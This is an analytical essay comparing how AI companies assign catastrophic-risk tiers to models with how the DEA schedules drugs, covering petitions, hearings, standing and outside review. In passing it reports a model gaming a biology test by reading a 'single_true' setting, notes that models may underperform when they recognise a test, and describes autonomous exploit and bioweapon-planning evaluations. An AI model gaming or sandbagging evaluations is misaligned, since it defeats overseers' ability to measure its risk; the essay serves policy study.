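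Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, while acknowledging that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses that threshold. Given how well the model did with human experts, the company would have needed compelling evidence to avoid that classification. Anthropic had presumed danger as a temporary measure for one model in 2025, and a year later it started from that presumption with a new model.

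CB-2 was harder. The best evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed it came from an exercise about protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The judges estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

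This is roughly the result one would expect if the model had made specialist knowledge worthless. But six teams is very few. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the same result could occur without extraordinary luck even if specialists were still slightly better. All six teams also had the model, so the figure of 40 to 95 days is the judges' guess, not a measurement.

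But in a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Red-teamers found that the model was good at combining published knowledge but poor at coming up with anything new. It was also overoptimistic, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

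Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called it "near the border". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and might already be able to replace a world-class specialist in a few areas, so it added new filters on advanced biology to Fable 5. It applied the third standard of proof in words instead of a number, describing the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model.

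Anthropic therefore held the same model to different standards, treating doubt as enough to cross CB-1 but not CB-2. Under the CB-1 standard, Mythos 5 would very likely have crossed CB-2 as well, since Anthropic thought some of the substitution might already be possible. The extra filters make this matter less for safety, but Anthropic added them at its own discretion, not because the threshold required them. Someone who read only the rating would not have known to expect them.

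Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the policy since the previous report.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but criticised how the company reached that conclusion. Much of the case rested on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the resources of the model, whose budget was worth about $50, so its score might understate its abilities. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a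 version to test for other risks.

In November, Mythos 5.2 stayed below CB-2 too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". I think this is the most important complaint about the CB-2 findings. In a new exercise, judges estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The June estimate for the weaker Mythos 5 averaged 72.5 days. The tasks were different, so the drop can't be used to compare the models, but it shows that such an estimate can't serve as a threshold unless the task stays the same.

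### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI used the second standard of proof when it announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. By September 1, it had switched to the first standard.

There are two ways for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity, and either is enough:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
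- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

("Hardened" means that the system has strong defences beyond the usual ones. An attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't know about is called a zero-day exploit.)

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score was partly misleading because the flaws were public and Astra may have seen some of them in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different 2024 flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

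Other tests showed a similar jump. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities, ran the last two.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking into software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
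| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The most persuasive evidence came from two experiments on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked it to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

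This is much closer to direct proof than anything in the biology assessments, because the testers saw the model do the dangerous thing. But it doesn't quite match the definition, since one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. The successes in Irregular's tests included browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One could reasonably argue that Astra had not crossed the threshold.

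OpenAI had good reason to reject that argument, because its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone with more time or better tools might get further. A model that can beat two well-defended systems in under two days each can probably beat others. But that is an inference, so even the September finding was partly precautionary.

OpenAI used the weaker standard to tighten security straight away, then gathered the evidence for a firm rating. That order is worth copying, and OpenAI could follow it because it had a decisive experiment that took hours. Anthropic had no such experiment for CB-1, and its laboratory trial was out of date by the time it finished.

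OpenAI's biology rating for Astra looks more like Anthropic's. OpenAI used four tests for the Critical threshold, set a numerical cutoff for each, and found that Astra fell short of all four. For example, Astra scored 0.528 on predicting how altered virus shells assemble, where the cutoff was 0.600. Stating the cutoffs partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic, since anyone can see how far a model is from reaching them. But OpenAI calls them preliminary. It admits that choosing cutoffs for the three newest tests was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to do so.

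Anthropic and OpenAI use different versions of the virus-shell test, both from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's threshold is beating a specialised protein model. That model scores only 0.288 on OpenAI's version, where Astra beats it easily but is still below OpenAI's threshold. Comparing the two versions directly is risky because they use different data and scoring. Even so, Anthropic treats as notable roughly the level of performance that OpenAI considers well short of alarming.

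### A presumption needs a way out

Marijuana's place in Schedule I was also supposed to be provisional. In August 1970 the federal health department advised Congress to keep it there at least until studies then under way were finished. In 1972 a national commission recommended decriminalizing possession for private use, but President Nixon rejected the advice. The Controlled Substances Act did not make the placement expire or require anyone to review it when the evidence came in, so it was left to petitioners to reopen the question.

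It was reasonable to restrict a drug while researchers studied it, but it was a mistake not to specify what finding would end the restriction and when someone had to check. A temporary scheduling order handles this better because it expires unless DEA completes the ordinary scheduling process.

In its 2025 decision, Anthropic said it could turn the safeguards off if it found that the model was below the threshold, but it set no date and named no test result that would be sufficient. Its models had already passed most of the quick tests, so it is unclear what that result could have been. OpenAI is slightly more specific about Astra's High rating in biology, saying that laboratory uplift studies might change its conclusion.

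A company can also narrow a precaution without settling the question behind it. Anthropic made Fable 5's new filters deliberately broad so that it could release the model sooner, and at launch it promised to make them more precise. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the number of biology requests the filters blocked by about 85 percent, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Most biologists regained use of the model without a change in its rating.

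An AI company loses customers when its safeguards block legitimate work, so it has a reason to keep looking for ways to relax them, whereas the DEA loses nothing when a drug stays in Schedule I. I worry less about AI safeguards that outlive their purpose than about a company that relaxes them because the evidence is merely inconvenient. Stating in advance what the company must show before it relaxes a safeguard helps with both problems.

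### Testing a molecule and testing a model

The comparison with drugs is weakest in what is being tested. Evidence about a drug accumulates because the drug doesn't change. Fentanyl is the same molecule it was in 1970, so a decades-old study of its effects still applies, and a laboratory in another country can repeat it on an identical sample.

A model's abilities depend on the tools, information and time it is given. Astra's browser attack used helper agents and debugging tools, and the same model answering questions in a chat window could not have done it. In one of Anthropic's RNA experiments, Mythos 5 got reports of eight earlier attempts and a longer time limit, and improved on most measures. Anthropic also expects that better tools and instructions could fix some of the weaknesses its red-teamers found, such as inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. Some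 evidence that a model is below a threshold may therefore disappear without any change to the model.

Further training changes the model itself, so a company can test a model in June and have a noticeably different one, built on the same base, by September. Fentanyl remains the same compound, so nobody has to re-test it when a chemist has a new idea.

The contrast is not complete, because a drug's effects also depend heavily on how people take it. Smoking crack cocaine is a different experience from snorting powder, though the active drug is the same. The pattern of abuse can also change, as it did when fentanyl spread from hospitals to the street. The DEA has to consider that pattern, so a drug's schedule has never depended on chemistry alone. But these changes in behavior usually take months or years, while a model can be given a new set of tools in an afternoon.

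Testing a model also has advantages over testing a drug on patients. A company can run thousands of copies at once, repeat a test under slightly different conditions, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. It can do much of this before the public uses the model.

However, the tests can fail in odd ways. OpenAI retired a biology test in which the model had to pick out the one protein among five that bound to its target. The model was not supposed to know that there was only one, but some versions of the model worked it out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". A model may also underperform, because it recognises the test or for some other reason, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

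This suggests that a rating should state the model's version, its tools, how much computing time it had, and the date. A rating of "below CB-2" with no conditions would suit a molecule, which stays the same, but a model may be able to do more with better tools. If a company rates a model below CB-2 in June and gives it better tools in July, it ought to check the model again.

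## Who can ask for a drug to be moved, and who decides

A drug's schedule can go out of date without any change in the drug itself, because doctors find a new use for it or many more people start misusing it. Somebody then has to persuade DEA to reconsider the schedule. HHS or any interested party can ask. Reform groups, governors, doctors and drug makers have filed petitions, and most waited years for an answer.

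### Petitions

Writing a petition is easy compared with the rest of the process. The *Hearings* chapter of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a petitioner to send DEA five copies of a letter with the text of the rule they want, their reasons, and a summary of any medical or scientific evidence they know of.

| Petitioner | Request | Filed | DEA's answer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORML | Marijuana off the schedules, or to V | May 1972 | Refused, March 1992 | Almost 20 years |
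| Unimed, a drug maker | Synthetic THC capsules from II to III | February 1995 | Granted, July 1999 | 4 years |
| Jon Gettman, an activist, and High Times | Marijuana out of I | July 1995 | Refused, March 2001 | 5 years |
| A physician | Hydrocodone combination painkillers from III to II | 1999 | Granted, August 2014 | 15 years |
| Coalition for Rescheduling Cannabis | Marijuana out of I | October 2002 | Refused, June 2011 | 8 years |
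| Bryan Krumm, a nurse practitioner | Marijuana out of I | December 2009 | Refused, August 2016 | 6 years |
| Governors of Rhode Island and Washington | Marijuana to II | November 2011 | Refused, August 2016 | 4 years |

The two successful petitions were about medicines that FDA had approved and pharmacies already sold. DEA refused every petition about the marijuana plant.

The petitioners wanted different things. Unimed wanted its capsules to be easier to prescribe, while the physician wanted hydrocodone to be harder to prescribe. The governors were dealing with a conflict between state and federal law. Both states allowed medical marijuana, but federal prosecutors had warned that dispensaries could face charges, as could the state employees who licensed them in Washington. Christine Gregoire, Washington's governor, had vetoed most of a dispensary bill that spring because of the warning.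 Moving marijuana to Schedule II would have let her treat it more like other medicines.

DEA can also refuse quickly. In February 2022 Sunil Aggarwal, a palliative care doctor in Seattle, asked it to move psilocybin to Schedule II, hoping to offer the drug to dying patients. DEA refused in September. A federal appeals court sent the case back the next year because DEA had not explained the refusal properly.

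### Where the years go

After accepting a petition, DEA gathers data and asks HHS for an evaluation. FDA's Controlled Substance Staff writes it, according to FDA's *Controlled Substance Staff Functional Roles*. If DEA then finds substantial evidence for a change, it publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and holds a hearing if an interested person requests one. An administrative law judge runs the hearing and recommends a decision. The head of DEA issues the final rule, which a court can review.

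A case can stop at any of these steps.

| Step | Time limit for the agency | Example of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the petition | A "reasonable period" | DEA's predecessor refused to file NORML's 1972 petition, and a court overturned the refusal in 1974 |
| Gather data and ask HHS | None | DEA took 21 months with the 2002 petition |
| HHS evaluation | A "reasonable time" | HHS took more than two years with the same petition |
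| Refuse the petition or propose a rule | A "reasonable period" to refuse, none to propose | DEA had HHS's answer to the 2002 petition for over four years before refusing |
| Hearing | None, but it must wait 30 days after the proposal | The first hearing on the 2024 marijuana proposal stopped in January 2025 and never resumed |
| Final decision | "As soon as practicable" | DEA took 15 months to reject the judge's 1988 recommendation on marijuana |
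| Court review | None | NORML's case ended in 1994 |

Outsiders have much firmer deadlines than the agencies do. They have 30 days from the proposed rule to request a hearing, and 30 days from a final decision to challenge it in court. DEA and HHS mostly have to act within a "reasonable" time. The main exception is the 90-day limit for scheduling a newly approved medicine. FDA approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabis, in June 2018, and DEA had moved it to Schedule V by the end of September.

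A petitioner who gets no answer can ask a court to order one. Supporters of the 2002 petition did this in May 2011, and DEA denied the petition within weeks. The denial still helped them, because it gave them a decision to appeal.

DEA has been slow with other kinds of petition too. Religious groups can ask it for an exemption to use a controlled drug in worship. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024) found that 24 petitioners had asked between fiscal year 2016 and January 2024, and that DEA had granted none. One had been waiting almost eight years. GAO recommended that DEA set timeframes, and DEA agreed. DEA sent a draft rule to the Justice Department's policy office in January 2026, got it back with comments a month later, and was still working through the comments when GAO last updated its page.

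Some of the delay in scheduling cases is defensible, because reviewing the research on marijuana is a big job and a hasty evaluation would be easy to attack in court. But HHS took less than eleven months to answer President Biden's 2022 request for a review of marijuana, and Attorney General Garland proposed the new rule nine months after that. The two governors had waited more than twice as long for a refusal. HHS had a head start in 2022 because it had evaluated marijuana for the 2016 refusals, but the scientific work is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Petitioners usually lack a president's power to make an agency treat a review as urgent.

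### The hearing that never took place

Anyone could send written comments on Garland's proposal, but taking part in the hearing was harder. Participants can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and DEA's regulations reserve this role for an "interested person", defined as someone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a rule or proposed rule. Lawyers call this kind of personal stake "standing".

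More than 160 people and organisations applied to take part, according to DEA's account in the Federal Register. Anne Milgram, then head of DEA, chose 25, including supporters and opponents of rescheduling. By November 19, 2024, five of them had withdrawn, signalled that they would not take part, or failed to answer the judge's orders. The judge, John Mulrooney, then made the participants show their standing again and ruled that some could not continue independently.

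Two supporters of rescheduling, the cannabis grower Village Farms and the veterans' group Hemp for Victory, made the more basic argument that DEA was biased. The agency was supposed to defend the proposal, but they believed it wanted the proposal to fail. They also accused DEA of having private contacts with opponents while it was choosing participants. DEA had written to a dozen applicants asking for more information to support their requests, and most of them opposed rescheduling.

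Asking an applicant to complete a form is not improper in itself, but other applicants did not get the same chance and did not know about the letters. DEA had also given outsiders reason to doubt its commitment by saying it was undecided about the proposal.

Judge Mulrooney refused to remove DEA from the case because he concluded he had no power to do so. On January 13, 2025, eight days before testimony was due to begin, he let the two supporters of rescheduling appeal to the head of DEA and stayed the hearing until the appeal was over. Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) wrongly describes this as DEA pausing the hearing on its own initiative.

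Still, the appeal went to the head of the agency they were accusing, who had no deadline for deciding it. The hearing stayed on hold for more than 15 months, during which Mulrooney retired. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the rulemaking as quickly as the law allowed. The agencies had still taken no final action on the proposal by then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025).

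### Seven opponents and the government

On April 28, 2026, DEA cancelled the old hearing and announced a new one. It said starting again would be faster than reviving the old case and would best ensure "fairness and transparency". It also complained that Mulrooney's rulings on participants, witnesses and timing had "indelibly imprinted the proceedings".

DEA (2026) then named the participants:

- the National Drug & Alcohol Screening Association, a trade group for drug testing
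- the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation
- Smart Approaches to Marijuana, which campaigns against legalisation
- Nebraska, Idaho, Indiana and Louisiana, appearing together
- DUID Victim Voices, which represents victims of drugged driving
- Kenneth Finn, the pain specialist
- Phillip Drum, a pharmacist

All seven opposed rescheduling. NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026) reports that DEA turned away NORML and other reform groups.

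The definition of an interested person gives DEA a legal reason for this choice. A company that expects to lose business under a new rule is adversely affected by it, but a patient who wants the rule is not. Oddly, that patient can petition to change marijuana's place in Schedule I because it harms them, but may lose the right to take part in the hearing if DEA proposes exactly what they asked for.

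One argument for hearing only from opponents is that a hearing lets the people a rule would harm test the government's evidence, while supporters already have the government on their side. Another is that fewer participants make for a shorter hearing. The second hearing finished on July 15, 78 days after DEA announced it, while the first had not reached its main testimony after four and a half months.

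But the argument depends on the government making the supporters' case well, and its own witnesses gave the opponents some of their best evidence. A reform group could have questioned those witnesses again or called doctors whom DEA didn't call. The lack of such a group also affects any later court review, because a court reviewing the rule works mainly from the record of the proceeding. Supporters' written comments are in that record, but nobody cross-examined a witness on their behalf.

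If DEA moves marijuana to Schedule III, the people most likely to sue will be opponents, who would struggle to argue that DEA excluded them. If it refuses, the likely challengers will be supporters, who could make that argument. DEA's choice of participants was therefore less legally risky for a government that meant to reschedule than for one that was undecided. DEA could have chosen differently, since Milgram had applied the same definition in 2024 and admitted both sides.

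### Getting into court

Standing also limits who can challenge a scheduling decision in court. Federal law lets anyone "aggrieved" by a final decision ask an appeals court to review it, but the courts require a concrete injury as well. When Gettman and High Times sued over the refusal of their 1995 petition, the appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2002. Their right to petition DEA and get an answer did not give them standing to sue over that answer.

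The backers of the 2002 petition got further because of Michael Krawitz, a disabled Air Force veteran. His doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs would not complete the forms he needed for a state marijuana programme, so he had to pay an outside doctor. In 2013 the court accepted this expense as an injury that federal scheduling had helped to cause. It therefore heard the case, but ruled for DEA.

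The lawsuits now come from opponents of rescheduling. The April 2026 order on medical marijuana relied on the power to schedule drugs under a treaty, so opponents had no hearing at which to contest it. On May 4, six days after the order was published, Smart Approaches to Marijuana and the drug-testing association filed a joint *Petition for Review* (2026) asking the Washington court to set it aside. Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana filed their own petition for review.

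These challengers also had places at the summer hearing, but winning there would not undo the April order, because the hearing concerned only the broader proposal. The states and the trade group will have to show that the order injures them. A trade group could point to lost business, and a state could point to the cost of enforcing its own laws.

The challengers have some support from the 1977 decision in *NORML v. DEA*. The Washington court held that the treaty power covers only the minimum control a treaty requires, and that DEA must use the ordinary process, including an HHS evaluation, to decide on anything stricter. The challengers can argue that choosing between schedules belongs in that process. The government can answer that Schedule III is the minimum, citing OLC's 2024 conclusion that Schedule III, with some extra restrictions, would satisfy the main drug treaty. That answer is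 plausible, but it relies on the government's own reading of the treaty.

Even a successful challenge may not settle where a drug belongs. During NORML's 22-year case, the Washington court sent the matter back to the agency several times but never moved marijuana to another schedule. Judges can reject DEA's reasons or procedure, but DEA can then reach the same result with better reasons.

### Health officials and the police

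The head of DEA chooses who takes part in a hearing, receives the judge's recommendation and makes the final decision. Congress meant HHS to limit that power. Marks argues from how Congress wrote the Act that HHS has largely failed to do so.

The Nixon administration's first bill gave the Attorney General sole authority over scheduling. The Senate kept that arrangement, under which the Attorney General had to seek the health secretary's advice but could ignore it. The American Psychiatric Association objected with "alarm and dismay", and a representative of the American Medical Association wanted health officials to make the final decision on scientific and medical questions. The House rewrote the bill so that the secretary's recommendations would bind the Attorney General on those questions, and Congress enacted the House version.

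Everyone accepts that HHS can prevent a drug from being controlled at all. Marks argues that HHS's findings can also rule out particular schedules. For example, if HHS finds that a drug has an accepted medical use, DEA should not be able to put it in Schedule I by finding that it has none.

The dispute is over how long HHS's scientific and medical findings bind DEA. The U.S. Code (2011) makes HHS's recommendations on scientific and medical questions "binding on the Attorney General" and gives no end date. But in *Grinspoon*, the Boston court held that DEA must only ask for a recommendation and need not follow it. DEA has maintained since at least 2011 that the findings stop binding it once it publishes a proposed rule. OLC agreed in its 2024 opinion, but HHS and Marks believe the findings bind DEA until the rulemaking ends.

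OLC's view has a practical advantage, because if HHS's findings still bound DEA, a hearing could not correct mistakes that witnesses exposed. But DEA could send the new evidence back to HHS and ask it to reconsider, which would take longer and would leave the medical judgment with the department Congress chose. The drafting history also favours Marks, since the House changed the bill to keep law enforcement officials from making the final decisions on science. In a 2006 case about Oregon's assisted suicide law, the Supreme Court also read the Act as leaving medical judgments to the health secretary.

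HHS has sometimes used its power. In 2018 it withdrew its recommendation of Schedule I for the main active chemicals in kratom, a plant that people take for pain and opioid withdrawal. Brett Giroir, the official responsible, told DEA that scheduling would hold back research. DEA has not scheduled kratom since. According to Marks, HHS more often adopts DEA's findings and proposals.

GAO found that DEA followed HHS in all 84 decided cases, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that HHS defers to DEA. The two agencies would also agree every time if HHS approved whatever DEA wanted.

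HHS can also change its advice before DEA makes a final decision. HHS first advised against a stricter schedule for hydrocodone, then recommended one after DEA asked again. A count of final decisions would show agreement in that case, although the two agencies had disagreed for years.

The choice of cases also matters. DEA sends most drugs to HHS, so it could avoid asking when it expected a refusal. Cases in which HHS blocks a proposal may never produce a final scheduling rule. The hardest cases take longest, so they are more likely to be among the 11 that DEA had not decided by GAO's cutoff. The marijuana proposal has no final decision, so it can't be one of the 84 decided cases. Many of those 84 were probably easy, such as a new synthetic opioid that both agencies considered dangerous.

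A better test would compare what DEA wanted when it asked for each evaluation with what HHS recommended. If HHS often recommended a different schedule and DEA then adopted it, that would be good evidence health officials were in charge. If HHS nearly always endorsed DEA's first choice, Marks's account would look stronger, though the agencies might have read the same evidence the same way. Auditors could check the texts for copied passages and ask staff whether they had ever changed a recommendation because DEA objected.

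Marks wants HHS to use its existing powers, which would not require a new law. But HHS and the Justice Department both answer to the president, so neither can check the other for long if the president takes a side. HHS challenged DEA's definition of medical use after Biden asked for a review. DEA then defended HHS's position at a hearing that Trump had ordered the Attorney General to speed up.

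## Who can change or contest an AI tier

Anyone with an interest in a drug's schedule can petition the DEA to change it, and the DEA must eventually answer. AI companies don't have to answer outsiders who ask them to change a risk tier. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own thresholds and have since rewritten them, and neither has to invite public comment first. Laws in the European Union, California and New York limit this freedom a little, mostly by making companies disclose their decisions.

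### How OpenAI removed two levels and a risk

OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and tracked four kinds of risk. One was persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI was cutting the levels to High and Critical and would handle persuasion outside the framework.

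In 2024, OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. A year later, OpenAI had removed both the persuasion category and the Medium level. Congress similarly exempted alcohol and tobacco from the Controlled Substances Act, but it had to pass a law to do so.

OpenAI had a fair case for dropping the lower levels. Its 2023 rules allowed it to release both Low and Medium models, so the distinction made little difference to release decisions. Its case for no longer tracking persuasion is weaker. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion arguably fails this criterion because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it, but slow harm can be severe. OpenAI still restricts political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations, but no level of persuasive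 ability now obliges it to add safeguards before a release.

OpenAI also allowed itself to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

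The public admission is the most useful of these conditions, because it would give critics a specific decision to dispute. The promise to stay more protective than a rival is less reassuring. If two companies had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the other's level, then lower them again when the other did. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

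A company's summary of its changes can also leave things out. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the new framework had narrowed an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and that the list of changes omitted this.

OpenAI has not finished the rewrite it promised in August 2026, but it has already changed its practice. Constantin reports that the company now monitors all the text its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning, which adds about 20 percent to the computing cost.

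It is also unclear who inside OpenAI is responsible for the work, and so who would handle a petition. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate people now handle biology and cybersecurity.

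### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's first policy in 2023 committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model passed a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic blamed the ambiguity of its thresholds and the turn in American politics towards competitiveness and growth. It also argued that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards it had envisaged, citing a report in which RAND, a research institute, described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible". Underlying these reasons was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace of development if a careful one stops and the others carry on.

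Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which probably requires security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic commits to delay its own models to meet such standards only in limited cases, chiefly when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors also have strong safety measures.

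The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and the roadmap, whose goals Anthropic grades itself, have replaced the old commitment. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February, to find ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The target date was January 1, 2027. Anthropic marked the goal complete on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

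In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive. They worry that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will loosen their own policies without adopting the new reports. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They suggest it could have promised a minimum budget for the roadmap, or required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level.

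They note in Anthropic's favour that its old commitment was never absolute. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic already had something like OpenAI's clause. They think being honest about that is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

A company that assigns its own tiers can have a reason to rate its models too low. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Milder consequences make an honest rating more likely, but they also weaken the protection it provides. Having someone else assign the rating would avoid this trade-off.

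Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; stated that the company may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
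| 3.4 | July 8 | Redefined the research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report; limited fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

According to Anthropic, version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was still the latest on December 2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, with a list of what changed. The DEA must publish a proposed rule and take comments before it moves a drug to another schedule.

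The July change to the research threshold shows why outside comments might help. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed, but AI tools doubled that reduced speed, so the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement rather than a steady trend. The reasoning is sensible, and Anthropic published it. But the company was narrowing a threshold that its models were approaching, which invites the same suspicion as the medical-use test HHS wrote while reviewing marijuana. If outsiders had been able to comment on a draft, Anthropic would have had to answer that suspicion before the definition took effect.

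### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The second condition is met if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust judges that the redactions are that extensive. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

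Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, and thought it should at least request a review of the next one.

Most outside review so far has been voluntary, and METR has done much of it. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Much of the case rested on a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had judged only the evidence in the original report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as a result of the review.

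The terms of these reviews have varied a lot. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, had ten business days of access to the model, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

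In November, METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Its stock market filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, still placed that model below the threshold.

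Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But they leave it unclear whether compulsory review now applies, because that depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The company would also have to settle this.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access", and proposes making them part of federal law. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded evaluators can find mistakes that a reader of published reports would miss. But they work by agreement with the company, and neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework lets an outside reviewer overrule a rating.

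### Rebuttals and alerts in the EU

The EU's AI Act has something closer to a legal tier. It classifies the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" and requires their providers to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model trained with enough computing power is presumed to belong to this class.

Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the test. In the same notice, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test. For instance, the provider might show that a very large training run produced a model no better than much smaller ones. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

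The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption missed, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. This right covers only models that the Commission designated, so a provider whose first rebuttal of the presumption failed would have to go to court.

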